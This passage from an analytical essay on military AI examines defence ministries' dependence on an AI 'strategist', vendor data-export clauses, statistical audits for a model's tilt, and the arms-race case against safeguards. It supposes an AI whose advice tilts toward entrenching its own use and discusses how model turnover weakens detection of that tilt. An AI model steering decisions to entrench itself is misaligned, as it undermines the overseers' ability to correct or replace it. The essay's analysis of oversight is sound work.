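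A vendor could comply with such clauses by handing over ten years of raid data, yet still keep the reasons for each battery's firing rules in a form that only its own model uses well. The ministry could check whether the clauses work by having a rival vendor run a simulated defence from the exported records for a week each year. The ministry would be just as dependent on AI even after a successful switch to another vendor.

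Replacing models often also makes a tilt harder to detect. Under the memo, vendors should be able to deploy new models within 30 days of public release. If a ministry changed models every month and made two near-tied decisions a week, the auditor would have only eight or nine recommendations from each model. Pooling the counts for successive models from one vendor would help, provided the models leaned the same way.

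### A rival that does not hold back

All these measures take time, money or some of the strategist's usefulness, and a rival state might skip them. The January memo says that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The objection is strong if the strategist is superhuman. If it can stop 95 raids in 100 and human crews can stop only 80, a state that delays its use to protect the crews' skills lets through 15 more raids in every 100. If the state then loses the war, it may lose its general staff too.

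One reply is that dependence is itself a military weakness. In an invented example, crews using the strategist stop 95 percent of raids without the safeguards and 93 percent with them. When the strategist is disabled, the crews stop 78 percent if the safeguards have kept them in practice, and 65 percent otherwise. The safeguards then improve the defence if the enemy can disable the strategist for more than about 13 percent of raids. They could be worthwhile at a much lower percentage if the enemy saved its attack on the strategist for its largest raid. But if the enemy can't disable the strategist at all, the safeguards let through two more raids in every hundred, which will be hard to accept even for the sake of long-term independence.

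The rival may also be entrenching its own strategist, which could weaken it in a long conflict but would matter little in a short one. An agreement between the two states to keep human staffs in charge would help both, but each would find it very hard to verify what the other's planners were using.

A better reply is that a state can move fast without rewarding use for its own sake. The memo directs the Pentagon to base future funding decisions principally on measures of AI usage and "mission impact". A critic writing in Inkstick complains that it measures success by how fast the department adopts AI, not by reliability or performance. The critic overlooks mission impact, but the concern about usage is fair. Funding systems according to usage could select for those whose advice entrenches their own use. A state in a race wants to win battles, and it could fund systems on mission impact alone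 without slowing down.

Rivalry is therefore a much stronger argument against some safeguards than others. In a fast war, a three-point hurdle or a committee that takes a month to approve a radar feed could lead to deaths, so a state would probably have to relax both in an emergency, with a date for restoring them. An auditor can count the strategist's choices afterwards, so that safeguard doesn't slow anything down. The Pentagon's memo requires portable interfaces to gain speed, since a force that can replace its AI quickly can also adopt a better one sooner.
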